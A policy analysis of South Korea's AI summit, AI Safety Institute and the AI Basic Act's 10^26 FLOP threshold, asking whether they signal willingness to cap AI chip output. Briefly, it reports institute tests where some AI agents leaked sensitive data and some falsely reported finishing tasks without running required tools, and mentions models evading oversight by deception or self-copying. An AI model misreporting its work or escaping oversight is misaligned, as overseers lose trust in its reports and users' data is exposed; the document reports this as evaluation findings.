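# South Korea's AI summit, safety institute and compute threshold: do they suggest openness to limits on AI chips?

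## What is being asked, and what would count as evidence?

South Korea has taken three steps on AI safety since 2024. It co-hosted an international summit in Seoul, founded a state-funded AI Safety Institute, and passed the AI Basic Act, a framework law in force since 22 January 2026. The Act places safety duties on AI systems trained with a very large amount of computation. That computation happens on AI accelerators, which are processors built for training and running AI models. The most advanced accelerators depend on a kind of memory that only three companies produce, two of them Korean.

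South Korea regulates AI by the computing behind it, and it also sells parts that this computing requires. Some researchers want governments to restrain AI by limiting the supply of chips, and such a limit probably wouldn't work without Korea. Korea's compute rule, safety institute and summit might suggest that it is halfway to agreeing. Whether they do depends largely on what exactly Korea would be agreeing to, and on what its past acts show about its intentions.

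### What Korean factories make

An accelerator is a package that combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are memory chips piled on top of one another and wired together vertically. The processor can only calculate with numbers that have reached it, and HBM delivers them much faster than ordinary memory elsewhere in the server could. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, names SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron as the only producers of HBM. The two Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of it. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins processor to memory, so Korean HBM typically goes abroad as a component of another company's product. SK Hynix and Samsung also make ordinary memory for servers, phones and many other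 products, and Samsung manufactures some processors that other companies design.

### A total, not a speed

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The Korean threshold is 10^26, which about 10,000 A100s would reach in about a year at full speed.

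Many accounts of the Korean law misstate the threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, when it is the total number of operations used in training. An English version of the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of November 2025, has the mistake in its main text and the correct total in its annex. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a Stimson Center paper by Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), defines the unit in a footnote as operations in one second. The law firm ZwillGen also makes the mistake, though Cooley (2026), a competing firm, does not. The confusion probably comes from the abbreviation, since "FLOPs" can be a plural and "FLOPS" is a common way of writing a speed. One sentence in the Asia Business Daily spells the term out as operations per second and then calls it the total amount of calculation in training. Heim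 and Koessler recommend writing "FLOP", without the s, for the quantity.

The mistaken version is absurd if taken literally. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, performs 989 trillion operations a second, so reaching 10^26 operations a second would take about 100 billion of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

Mistaking the total for a speed also matters for the argument, because a total describes a training run and a speed describes a machine. Regulators can use either. Heim and Koessler point out that the American executive order of 2023 used both, setting a total for models and a separate reporting duty for computing clusters above a certain capacity per second. Anyone who reads the Korean figure as a speed will think that Korea already regulates the possession of hardware, when it actually regulates what a developer has done with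 hardware, which is much further from regulating chip production.

### Three kinds of rule

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. It does not forbid training above that amount. Under the AI Basic Act, a company may train a model with 10^26 FLOP, or ten times that, but if the system also meets the other conditions in the Act's implementing decree, the company must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They think compute is a crude proxy for danger, but one that is easy to measure and available before training starts. A threshold requires developers to change their behaviour, mostly by testing and documenting, but does not require memory factories to change anything.

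A *training cap* forbids training above a set amount of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, has drafted a treaty with such a rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. The ban would begin at a hundredth of the Korean threshold, and below the compute used for some models that already existed when the draft was written. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to stop training above the cap, and owners of data centres would have to admit inspectors, since any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s would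 have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chip production could continue so long as the authorities could track the chips. Korean firms might sell less if their customers had less use for accelerators, but the cap itself would not limit their output.

An *output cap* restricts how many AI chips, or how many of the parts they need, factories may produce in a given period. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists factory inspections that could check whether a plant was "only producing a maximum number of chips", and outlines a Chip Production Moratorium, which amounts to a cap of zero on new AI computing hardware. The attraction is that rival states don't need to know what each chip is doing, only that certain very large and delicate factories have stopped making new ones. The burden falls first on manufacturers such as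 TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, and later on developers, who face a shortage. The idea is uncommon even among people who favour strong international agreements. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two include caps on chip production, and one of those, the draft by Scher and colleagues, favours keeping the factories running under supervision.

This order of severity reflects Korea's position. Korea's largest stake in AI is its factories, so an output cap is by far the most serious of the three for it. A laboratory in California might well prefer a generous output cap to a strict training cap. Below, "limits on AI chips" means an output cap.

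Export controls differ from output caps, though discussions of chip policy often confuse the two. An export control restricts which buyers or countries may receive a product, so the total number of chips can stay the same or rise while the chips go elsewhere. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced additional licence requirements for exports of advanced AI chips. John Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI hub hopes rise*, thought that if Korea could find enough electricity, the new rule might strengthen its position as a regional computing hub, an effect nobody would expect from an output cap.

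### From the Seoul summit to November 2026

Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit with Britain in May 2024, under the conservative president Yoon Suk Yeol. The AI Safety Institute followed in November. On 3 December Yoon declared martial law, which the National Assembly voted down within hours. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, suspending him from office, and passed the AI Basic Act by agreement between the parties on 26 December. The Act was formally enacted on 21 January 2025 and took effect a year later.

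The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025. Lee Jae Myung, of the liberal Democratic Party, won the election that followed and took office on 4 June. Choi, Ko and colleagues' *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* describes his aim as making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Lee's government settled the threshold. The science ministry released a first draft of the implementing decree in September 2025 and a fuller one in November, and Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* records that the president signed the final text on 21 January 2026. The act and decree came into force the next day, with a grace period of at least a year. The ministry generally defers investigations and fines during that period, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

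For the rest of 2026, Korean policy was mostly about building AI. According to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), the revised decree that the government approved in July deals with public procurement, support for start-ups and help for vulnerable users. At the end of August Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice chair of the presidential council that sets AI policy, said that Korea must keep developing its own models because foreign governments could restrict access to the best ones at any time (Nam, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026). On 6 November the council resolved to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with separate legislation for defence (김, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 2026). Two weeks later the science ministry published draft rules to exempt data centres of up to 50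 megawatts outside the capital region from an assessment of their effect on the power grid (강, *비수도권 AIDC 50㎿ 이하 전평 면제…인정 기준도 구체화*, 2026).

The summit and the institute date from Yoon's presidency, the Act was passed by a parliament that had just impeached him, and Lee's ministry set the 10^26 threshold. People who agreed on little else made these decisions, so the three steps don't show a single government's intentions. Lee would make any decision on chips in the near future.

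### When an act is evidence

This report calls a government *willing* if it would keep its factories' output of AI chips under an agreed ceiling, provided the other producing countries did the same. Hardly any government would do so alone, so requiring that would settle the question in advance. An act is evidence of willingness only if a willing government would be more likely to perform it than an unwilling one.

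An example with invented numbers, which are not estimates for Korea, shows how much this matters. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 governments are willing to accept a cap, so the chance of willingness before any evidence is 10%. If 90% of the willing governments and 60% of the unwilling ones would host an AI safety summit, there would be 90 willing hosts and 540 unwilling ones. The chance that a host picked at random is willing would then be 90 in 630, or about 14%, which is about four percentage points higher than before.

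Now suppose a painful act that half of the willing governments would perform, but only 2% of the unwilling ones would. Fifty willing governments and 18 unwilling ones perform it. The chance that a government that does so is willing is 50 in 68, or about 74%, even though many willing governments would not do it. Refusals are also evidence. In the summit example, 10 willing governments and 360 unwilling ones decline to host, so a refusal would have pushed the estimate below 3%. An observer therefore learns little when a government makes an easy gesture, and rather more when it refuses.

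Korea's three steps together are weaker evidence than three independent steps would be. Three independent acts, each as weak as the invented summit, would raise the estimate from 10% to about 27%. But Korea's steps are connected. The Act itself provides for a safety institute, and a general wish to count as a serious AI country would explain all three steps. An observer who has already allowed for that wish on seeing the summit should be only slightly surprised by the institute, and should raise the estimate less for it than for the summit.

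The summit's 14% is so low because 60% of unwilling governments would have hosted one anyway. Evidence is stronger when fewer unwilling governments would have done the same thing, and three questions help to judge how many would have in a real case.

An action is stronger evidence of openness to limits if it placed a burden on Korea, because even an unwilling government has no reason to avoid an action that carries no burden. Duties that bind mainly foreign developers put little burden on the country that imposes them. Kyoungsic Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, argues that a compute threshold of 10^26 was high enough to ensure that very few models would ever meet it. If so, the threshold is weak evidence by this test.

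The test for each step is whether Korea would have taken it anyway, for reasons unrelated to accepting limits. The cost of a step doesn't settle this, because governments also spend heavily on prestige and industrial policy. When the science ministry published its draft decree, for example, the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called it a cornerstone for Korea's standing as one of the world's top three AI powers. A government that would never cap a factory's output can want that standing just as much as one that would.

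One test is whether a government's action concerns hardware. In CSET's English translation of the Basic Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the definition of "AI technology" includes hardware as well as software. But the Act's duties above the compute threshold fall on the companies behind AI systems, and a government can be sincerely strict with those companies while protecting its chipmakers from any limit. A connection with hardware is not enough by itself, either. A government that obeys an American export control gives up chip sales, which is costly and concerns hardware, but it may do so only because Washington has left it very little choice.

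## What did Korea take on by co-hosting the Seoul summit and founding a safety institute?

Neither step obliges Korea to limit anything. At the summit, governments agreed on three statements of intent and sixteen companies made voluntary promises. The institute, which opened six months later, evaluates AI models but has no authority over the companies that build them. Korea did gain contacts abroad, some skill at testing models and a reputation for taking AI safety seriously. These might one day help with an international agreement on chips, but a government with no interest in such an agreement would also have wanted them.

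### A summit with two hosts

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The participants decided to meet again every six months, first in South Korea and then in France, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an account by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The organisers billed the Seoul meeting as a "mini summit", and it had lower attendance and less press coverage than Bletchley.

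South Korea and the UK chaired the main sessions jointly. On 21 May 2024 President Yoon and Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, led an online meeting of world leaders, mainly on innovation and inclusivity. The next day Lee Jong-ho, the Korean science minister, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, led a meeting of ministers in Seoul on safety, sustainability and resilience. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a UK government press release from the opening day, sets out this programme. Korea alone ran the AI Global Forum, an all-day event that its foreign ministry organised at the same site. China was invited only to the ministers' meeting.

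Co-hosting the summit gave Korea standing. Ramage, in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, called the country an important facilitator of international discussions on AI. His employer, the Korea Economic Institute of America, is a registered agent of a Korean state research body, so his description is probably close to how Seoul wanted to be seen. Co-hosting also gave Yoon a joint newspaper article with Sunak and a platform to promise that Korea would found a safety institute by the end of the year. Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* listed leadership in the global AI race before reducing the harm that AI might do as the institute's two purposes.

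The Bletchley summit had been about safety. When Yoon opened the Seoul summit, he said it would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity", meaning roughly the growth of AI industries and a fair distribution of the benefits. Critics complained that the hosts' additions diluted the focus on safety, the one thing that had set the British summit apart from many other diplomatic meetings on AI. Researchers at CSIS thought the complaint was partly justified. French officials told them that safety would be only one of five topics at the next summit.

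The ministers' closing text gives the critics some support. Safety takes up the most space, with six of the thirteen paragraphs under the three themes, but the ministers used the phrase "we are committed" only under innovation and inclusivity. On safety, they wrote instead of recognising, acknowledging, encouraging and planning. Their commitments were to help small firms, universities and individuals get "AI-related resources", and to promote advances in the technology.

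### What the governments signed

Governments at the Seoul summit agreed to three texts, which appear together in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration, which calls for closer cooperation and mutually compatible national AI rules. They also agreed to its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which sets out plans for a network of safety institutes that would share tests, data and information about models. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. A fourth text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from companies.

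Anyone who searches the four texts for a connection to chip policy will find very little.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Mentions of thresholds | Mentions of compute, chips or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU | None | None |
| Statement of Intent on safety science | The same | None | None |
| Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Levels of severe risk, to be worked out later | One, of "low-power AI chips" |
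| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | Levels of intolerable risk, set by each company | None |

Chips are mentioned only once, in a paragraph about the environment. Ministers encouraged companies to use resources efficiently, for example by choosing low-power chips and running environmentally friendly data centres. This gives Samsung and SK Hynix a reason to make their chips more efficient, but not to sell fewer of them. If the promised wider access to AI-related resources includes access to computing power, providing it would usually take more chips.

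The ministers in Seoul said that they would identify thresholds based on risk, unlike the 10^26 compute threshold now in Korea's law. They wanted to establish the point at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody took measures to reduce them, and they gave two main examples of what could take a model past it. One was the ability to give real help to someone trying to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

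Applying a threshold of that kind requires testing what the model can do and then considering its safeguards and likely users, whereas a compute threshold requires only a count of operations. The two methods can therefore classify the same model differently. A model trained with a tenth of 10^26 FLOP might help a poisoner, and one trained with ten times as much might be harmless. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit in early 2025, and their statement contains no figures.

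The signatories also matter for a question about chips. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands joined Korea in the Ministerial Statement, and companies in all three are hard to replace in chipmaking. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, and China are not on the list. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, notes China's absence and describes the signatories to most of the summit's statements as largely Western-allied democracies.

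### The pledge that Samsung and Naver made

The companies' text is stricter than anything the governments signed. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the sixteen original signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Two are Korean, Samsung Electronics and the internet company Naver. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

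Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would decide in advance what level of severe risk was intolerable, explain how it planned to stay below that level, and publish all this as a safety framework by the French summit. If a model reached that level, the company would continue only if it judged that its countermeasures had brought the remaining risk back below it. If no countermeasure could do so, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

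That last clause is a promise to stop, which the Korean compute threshold does not require. Its weakness is that each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has exceeded it. Governments may advise on the limit, but the text gives them no veto and contains no penalties. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in the UK government release and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

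Unlike Naver, Samsung also makes HBM, but it signed as an AI developer and the pledge does not cover components. Samsung could keep the pledge and still sell memory for the accelerators of a developer that had broken its own. The pledge covers only "frontier AI", which the signatories defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced in existence, so a company whose models trail well behind the leaders has little to hold back. SK Hynix was not among the original sixteen signatories.

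By the three tests, the summit is weak evidence of openness to limits on AI chips. It placed little burden on Korea, since the state paid for a two-day, partly online event and took on no obligations affecting factories or data centres. Any burden from the company pledge falls on developers, most of them foreign.

Korea would almost certainly have hosted the summit even if it had no interest in limiting AI chips, judging by the other countries that have wanted the role. France hosted the next summit while its president, Emmanuel Macron, was speaking of an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure and investment, and India held one in February 2026. Governments that want to grow an AI industry like having the world's AI companies and ministers visit. The only mention of hardware is a sentence about electricity consumption.

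### The institute and its work

The Korean AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body under the science ministry. The AI Basic Act has since given it a legal basis.

The institute started small, with eight people on loan from ETRI on its opening day and plans for 18 by January 2025 and about 30 in the end, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Its British counterpart already had about 130, some reportedly on salaries of 200 million won a year, which made it easier to attract good researchers. An earlier plan, described in Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, had the same final size, with ten ETRI staff and about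 twenty new recruits. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director from the start, spoke of sharply increased funding for 2026, which the institute would use to expand its testing.

Korea AISI's *Organization* lists three research sections at the institute. One handles policy and foreign partners, one classifies risks and evaluates models, and one does more basic research. The institute's work on risk reflects the summit. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* includes, among the dangers that call for management at the national level, models that could help produce chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. Ministers had picked out the same two examples in Seoul.

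Between January 2025 and April 2026 the institute evaluated 42 models, Korean and foreign. For a long time outsiders could learn almost nothing from these evaluations. 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, reported that the list the institute published in May 2026 gave the names of the models and the categories of test but no results. The main exception was Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao, which the institute had assessed with a telecommunications standards body. People in the industry suspected that the institute was reluctant to expose the gap between Korean models and the best foreign ones. If they were right, the institute was protecting the Korean industry's image even though its job is to find faults in AI.

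The institute published its first detailed report on 15 June 2026. It and Singapore's safety institute had jointly tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Agents looked up, passed on or disclosed information they should have left alone, and those that were good at the task were not necessarily careful with the data. Some agents reported finishing a job without having run the tools it required. The report identifies the models only by letter. Kim said the institute would publish nearly everything in future unless the company concerned refused, and that it might still withhold some names at a company's request.

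Much of the remaining work is diplomatic. The international network of safety institutes promised in Seoul began in San Francisco a week before Korea's institute opened, and Korea AISI lists ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Kenya. In January 2026 Korea AISI hosted a four-day exchange, convened by the US State Department, on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first joint technical workshop with Japan's institute followed on 8 and 9 October, with 30 participants, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. There is also a memorandum with Canada.

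### What it cannot do

The institute cannot force a company to submit a model for testing, and it cannot block a release. Kim made both points to a ZDNet Korea reporter, 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, a few days before the institute's second anniversary. He said companies do not grant access just because the institute wants to evaluate something, and it would have to obtain access through diplomacy and changes to the rules. When the institute finds a danger, it supplies the evidence, and the company and the government decide whether to release or restrict the model. Its published duties concern models, systems and policy, and none involves inspecting chips, data centres or factories.

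The lack of authority matters most for access to the most advanced models, because they are foreign. Korea has tried to make up for it with memoranda of understanding. The science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026, and in June the ministry signed one with Anthropic and the institute signed one with OpenAI. MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) describes the OpenAI agreement as an exchange of evaluation methods, benchmarks and technical information. Under the Anthropic agreement, the company and the institute are to cooperate on evaluating models and autonomous agents, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*.

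These are reasonable things to agree on, but they don't include a right to see a model before the public does. In August, after all three memoranda, Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that Korea had no system or procedure for checking models before release, whereas major American developers had to go through government stress tests. The institute did take part in assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly deployed AI, but each of these checked a particular service. In November, Kim still described access to unreleased models as a problem to solve.

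Even a willing company may be unable to help. Korea AISI's quarterly forecast, announced in *다섯 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026), mentions that Anthropic temporarily suspended its Mythos-tier models in June 2026 in response to American export controls. Anthropic signed its memorandum in Seoul that same month.

None of this is a failure by the institute's own standards. On opening day Kim described it as "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and promised that Korean AI companies would meet no obstacles abroad. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* lists the competitiveness of Korean firms and their expansion overseas among its purposes. In 2026 Kim wanted other countries to accept Korean test results so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in every market. The plans he announced that November were mostly meant to help ordinary users.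 They included a website where people can report harm from AI, due in early 2027 at the soonest.

So the institute is no better evidence than the summit of Korea's openness to limits on chips. About thirty posts and a testing budget are a minor expense for a state that wants to be a leading AI power, and they cost the chip industry nothing. Korea also had good commercial reasons to found the institute. Its membership of the network, which includes Kenya and France, adds little evidence, because member governments have very different attitudes to regulation and, Kim told Yoo, cooperation stayed strong despite changes in American policy.

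Founding a safety institute should raise the estimate only slightly, as the invented figures used earlier illustrate. In that example, 90 hosts were willing and 540 were unwilling, so hosting a summit raised the chance of willingness to about 14%. Suppose 88% of the willing hosts and 80% of the unwilling ones went on to found an institute like Korea's. That would be about 79 willing governments and 432 unwilling ones, which would raise the estimate to about 15.5%.

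### What a later agreement could use

A better reason to take the two steps seriously is that they could prepare Korea to test advanced models if governments ever negotiated limits. Governments will probably not restrain a profitable industry unless they believe that the most advanced models are dangerous, and they will want tests that their rivals also accept. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's officials examine their best models, but both might accept testing by a third country with trained evaluators and good relations with other institutes.

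In September 2026, Kim told 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, that Korea intended to volunteer if the United States and China came to need evaluation by a third country. The idea was topical because Washington had just proposed to Beijing that each notify the other of serious AI accidents, though China had not yet given a clear answer. Kim also thought that an international control regime resembling the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might eventually emerge for AI. In August he had told the British officials who coordinate the network that Korea would take an active part in joint evaluations.

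On this view, the summit and the institute prepared Korea for a need that hasn't yet arisen. Korea has people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, and it has contacts in London, Tokyo and Singapore. It has also endorsed a statement that some AI risks could be severe. A country starting from nothing would need years to get that far, so if Korea did decide to accept limits, it could probably help implement them sooner than most.

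I would give this argument real weight as a claim about ability and very little as a claim about willingness.

Kim himself called the role of third-country evaluator a hope and a scenario that runs ahead of events. He heads a research institute and does not make trade policy, and he offered to test models. An output cap would depend on counting the memory stacks that leave a factory, which is a different skill from judging whether a model can break into a computer network.

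The role would also suit a government that meant to protect its chipmakers, because it would bring prestige and a seat in the negotiations at no cost to SK Hynix and Samsung. Kim said that Korea should be a country that discusses sanctions on AI, which is a sensible aim for any state that could lose a lot from them.

Working towards that role would not lead Korea to use fewer chips either. Kim made it a condition that Korea first acquire its own frontier AI technology and the ability to evaluate it. Testing also takes increasing amounts of computing power, because evaluators now have to watch agents work through long tasks many times. The institute has asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, which it would equip with AI hardware for Korean companies to share.

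## What does the AI Basic Act require above the compute threshold?

Of Korea's three steps, only the AI Basic Act imposes legal duties. It requires the companies behind the largest and riskiest systems to assess and reduce the risks, watch for accidents and report to the science ministry.

### Where the number comes from

Article 32 of the Act places safety duties on companies whose systems exceed a threshold of cumulative training compute, but Parliament left the threshold to a presidential decree. The *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, came out eight months before the Act took effect and describes the threshold only as "a certain standard". The science ministry later set it at 10^26 floating-point operations in Article 23 of the decree.

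When the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft decree in November 2025, it justified the figure by the progress of AI technology and by foreign regulation, citing the American standard of 10^26 as an example. An annex to the release lists the European Union's threshold as 10^25 and California's as 10^26, so the ministry followed the looser of the two. The release doesn't estimate what a model trained with that much compute might be able to do, or explain why danger should begin at that level.

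Citing "the American standard" was also slightly odd by then. President Biden's 2023 executive order had used a threshold of 10^26 for models, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, leaving state law, mainly California's.

The compute threshold is set in a decree, so the government can change it without a vote in parliament. It revised the decree in July 2026 but did not change the threshold.

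Article 32 also requires the ministry to issue a public notice, ranking below the Act and the decree, on how companies must carry out their duties. Such a notice is binding, unlike the ministry's guidelines. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025), the ministry released drafts of two notices and five guidelines in September 2025. It was still consulting on a draft of the safety notice in August 2026, seven months after the duties took effect.

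The fullest English account of that draft is *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), by BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. BSA criticizes the draft and asks the ministry to postpone the notice, but its paper quotes the important clauses, which cover points that the Act and the decree leave open. The rules below on counting compute, modified models and reporting deadlines come from the August draft, so the ministry could have changed them since.

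### Three conditions, all of them necessary

The decree applies the safety duties only to a system that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute, uses state-of-the-art AI technology, and poses a risk of broad and grave effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. ZDNet Korea confirmed in November 2026 that a system has to meet all three conditions, and the International Trade Administration lists the same criteria for American exporters.

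Many summaries mention only the first condition, the compute threshold. Cooley, working from the ministry's notice of the draft decree, describes any system at or above 10^26 as high-performance AI with safety obligations. BSA lists all three conditions correctly, but a page later writes that any AI above the compute threshold will be in scope. Such descriptions make the law look stricter than it is, because the second and third conditions, which the ministry added when it wrote the decree, can only reduce the number of systems covered.

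Neither of the added conditions is numerical. "State of the art" is presumably a moving standard, so a system that qualified in 2026 might not qualify in 2029, when better ones exist. The third condition requires a judgement about harm. A company could use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that designs scenery for video games and reasonably argue that it threatens nobody's life or rights.

Article 32 does not apply to a model that used less compute than the threshold, even if it is state-of-the-art and dangerous.

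The third condition closely resembles the Act's definition of high-impact AI, a separate category with separate duties. High-impact AI also has to pose a serious risk to life, safety or basic rights, but the Act ties it to a list of uses. In CSET's translation, the list includes drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, hiring, loan decisions and the assessment of schoolchildren. The definition doesn't depend on compute, so a program that ranks job applicants may be high-impact AI even if its maker trained it on one office computer. A very large general-purpose model may fall into both categories.

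The Act also exempts AI used only for national defence or national security, so a military model could far exceed the compute threshold without having to report to the ministry.

### How to count to 10^26

The draft notice counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. Companies may leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to the system's abilities. They could probably leave out an abandoned training run, though the draft doesn't define "substantial".

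The threshold applies to the total compute used across all stages of training. A developer might spend 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset, and another 2 × 10^25 on later training. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold, although neither stage is on its own. Compute used to run the finished model for customers does not count.

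The developer is normally responsible for meeting these duties. But if a company makes a "substantial modification" to someone else's model that turns it into a system meeting the conditions, that company takes on all the duties. Suppose an American developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a Korean company adds 3 × 10^25 of its own. If the other two conditions hold, the Korean company must assess risks over the system's whole life, including the original training, in which it had no part. The American developer has no duties under Article 32, because its own model was below the threshold. BSA objects that the company modifying the model can't see the training data or test results it would need.

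This should rarely happen through ordinary fine-tuning. A company that adds 1% to a model's compute will push it over the threshold only if the model was already at about 99% of it. This matters more when the later training makes up a large share of the total compute.

The draft also leaves unclear whether the duties apply to a model or to each system that uses it. One language model may be inside hundreds of products, from translation apps to customer-service chatbots. The developer would make one assessment if the duties apply to the model, but many companies might have to make their own if they apply to each system. The decree's conditions don't resolve this, because training compute is a property of the model, while the risk to life depends a good deal on how a product uses the model.

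### The duties in order

A company that meets the conditions must first identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, from development to operation. The draft notice defines risk as the likelihood of harm to someone's life, body or fundamental rights, combined with the severity of that harm. A company therefore has to consider unlikely disasters as well as common faults. Unlike the companies' pledge in Seoul, Article 32 sets no level of risk at which a company must abandon the system.

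The company must also run a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. The draft defines an incident as a case in which a risk becomes real or serious harm to public safety occurs "due to a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause". This wording fits accidents better than crimes. If a chatbot gives a poisoner accurate instructions, it has arguably worked as built, so it's unclear whether the developer would have to report the case.

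When an incident does occur, the draft requires three reports to the ministry:

- notice that the incident has happened, within 24 hours of the company becoming aware of it;
- an account of the first response, within 7 days of that notice;
- a final report, within 15 days of the same notice, on the cause, the scale of the harm, what the company has done about any remaining risk, and how it will prevent a repetition.

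If a company learned of an incident on the morning of 1 March and gave notice a day later, it would have to submit the second report by 9 March and the last by 17 March.

The company must also submit the results of its risk work to the science minister, whether or not there has been an incident. The Act doesn't require the minister's approval before training or release.

Cooley notes that the Act covers systems outside Korea if they affect users or markets inside it. A foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a local representative if it earned more than 1 trillion won in total or 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year, or had more than a million daily users in Korea. The representative answers the government's questions and handles the safety reports.

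### Fines, and a year without them

The largest administrative fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $21,000. That is 0.003% of annual revenue for a foreign company that only just meets the trillion-won sales test.

A company that fails to assess a model's risks doesn't seem to face even that fine directly. Cooley lists the grounds as failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, from an association of privacy professionals, gives much the same list, and neither list includes breaches of Article 32. To punish a company that had ignored its safety duties, the ministry would apparently have to investigate, order it to comply, and fine it if it refused.

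The ministry's orders matter more than its fines. It can suspend a service that threatens safety, which would hurt any company with a million Korean users a day far more than a fine of 30 million won. But a company whose service is suspended can still train models and buy accelerators.

The ministry is using little of this for now because the grace period is still running. It makes an exception for serious social harm, for which the International Trade Administration gives the examples of loss of life and human rights violations. The duties have applied since the Act took effect. 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* carries a column in which the lawyer Lee Keun-woo tells companies that the government has postponed the sanctions but not the obligations. A developer that met all three conditions in 2026 and did nothing would be breaking the law, but at very little risk to itself.

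### Was Korea first?

Korea's line is ten times as high as Europe's and the same as California's.

| | Korea | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Is compute enough by itself? | No, the system must meet two more conditions | Yes, unless the developer shows that its model is an exception | Yes for some duties; others bind only large developers |
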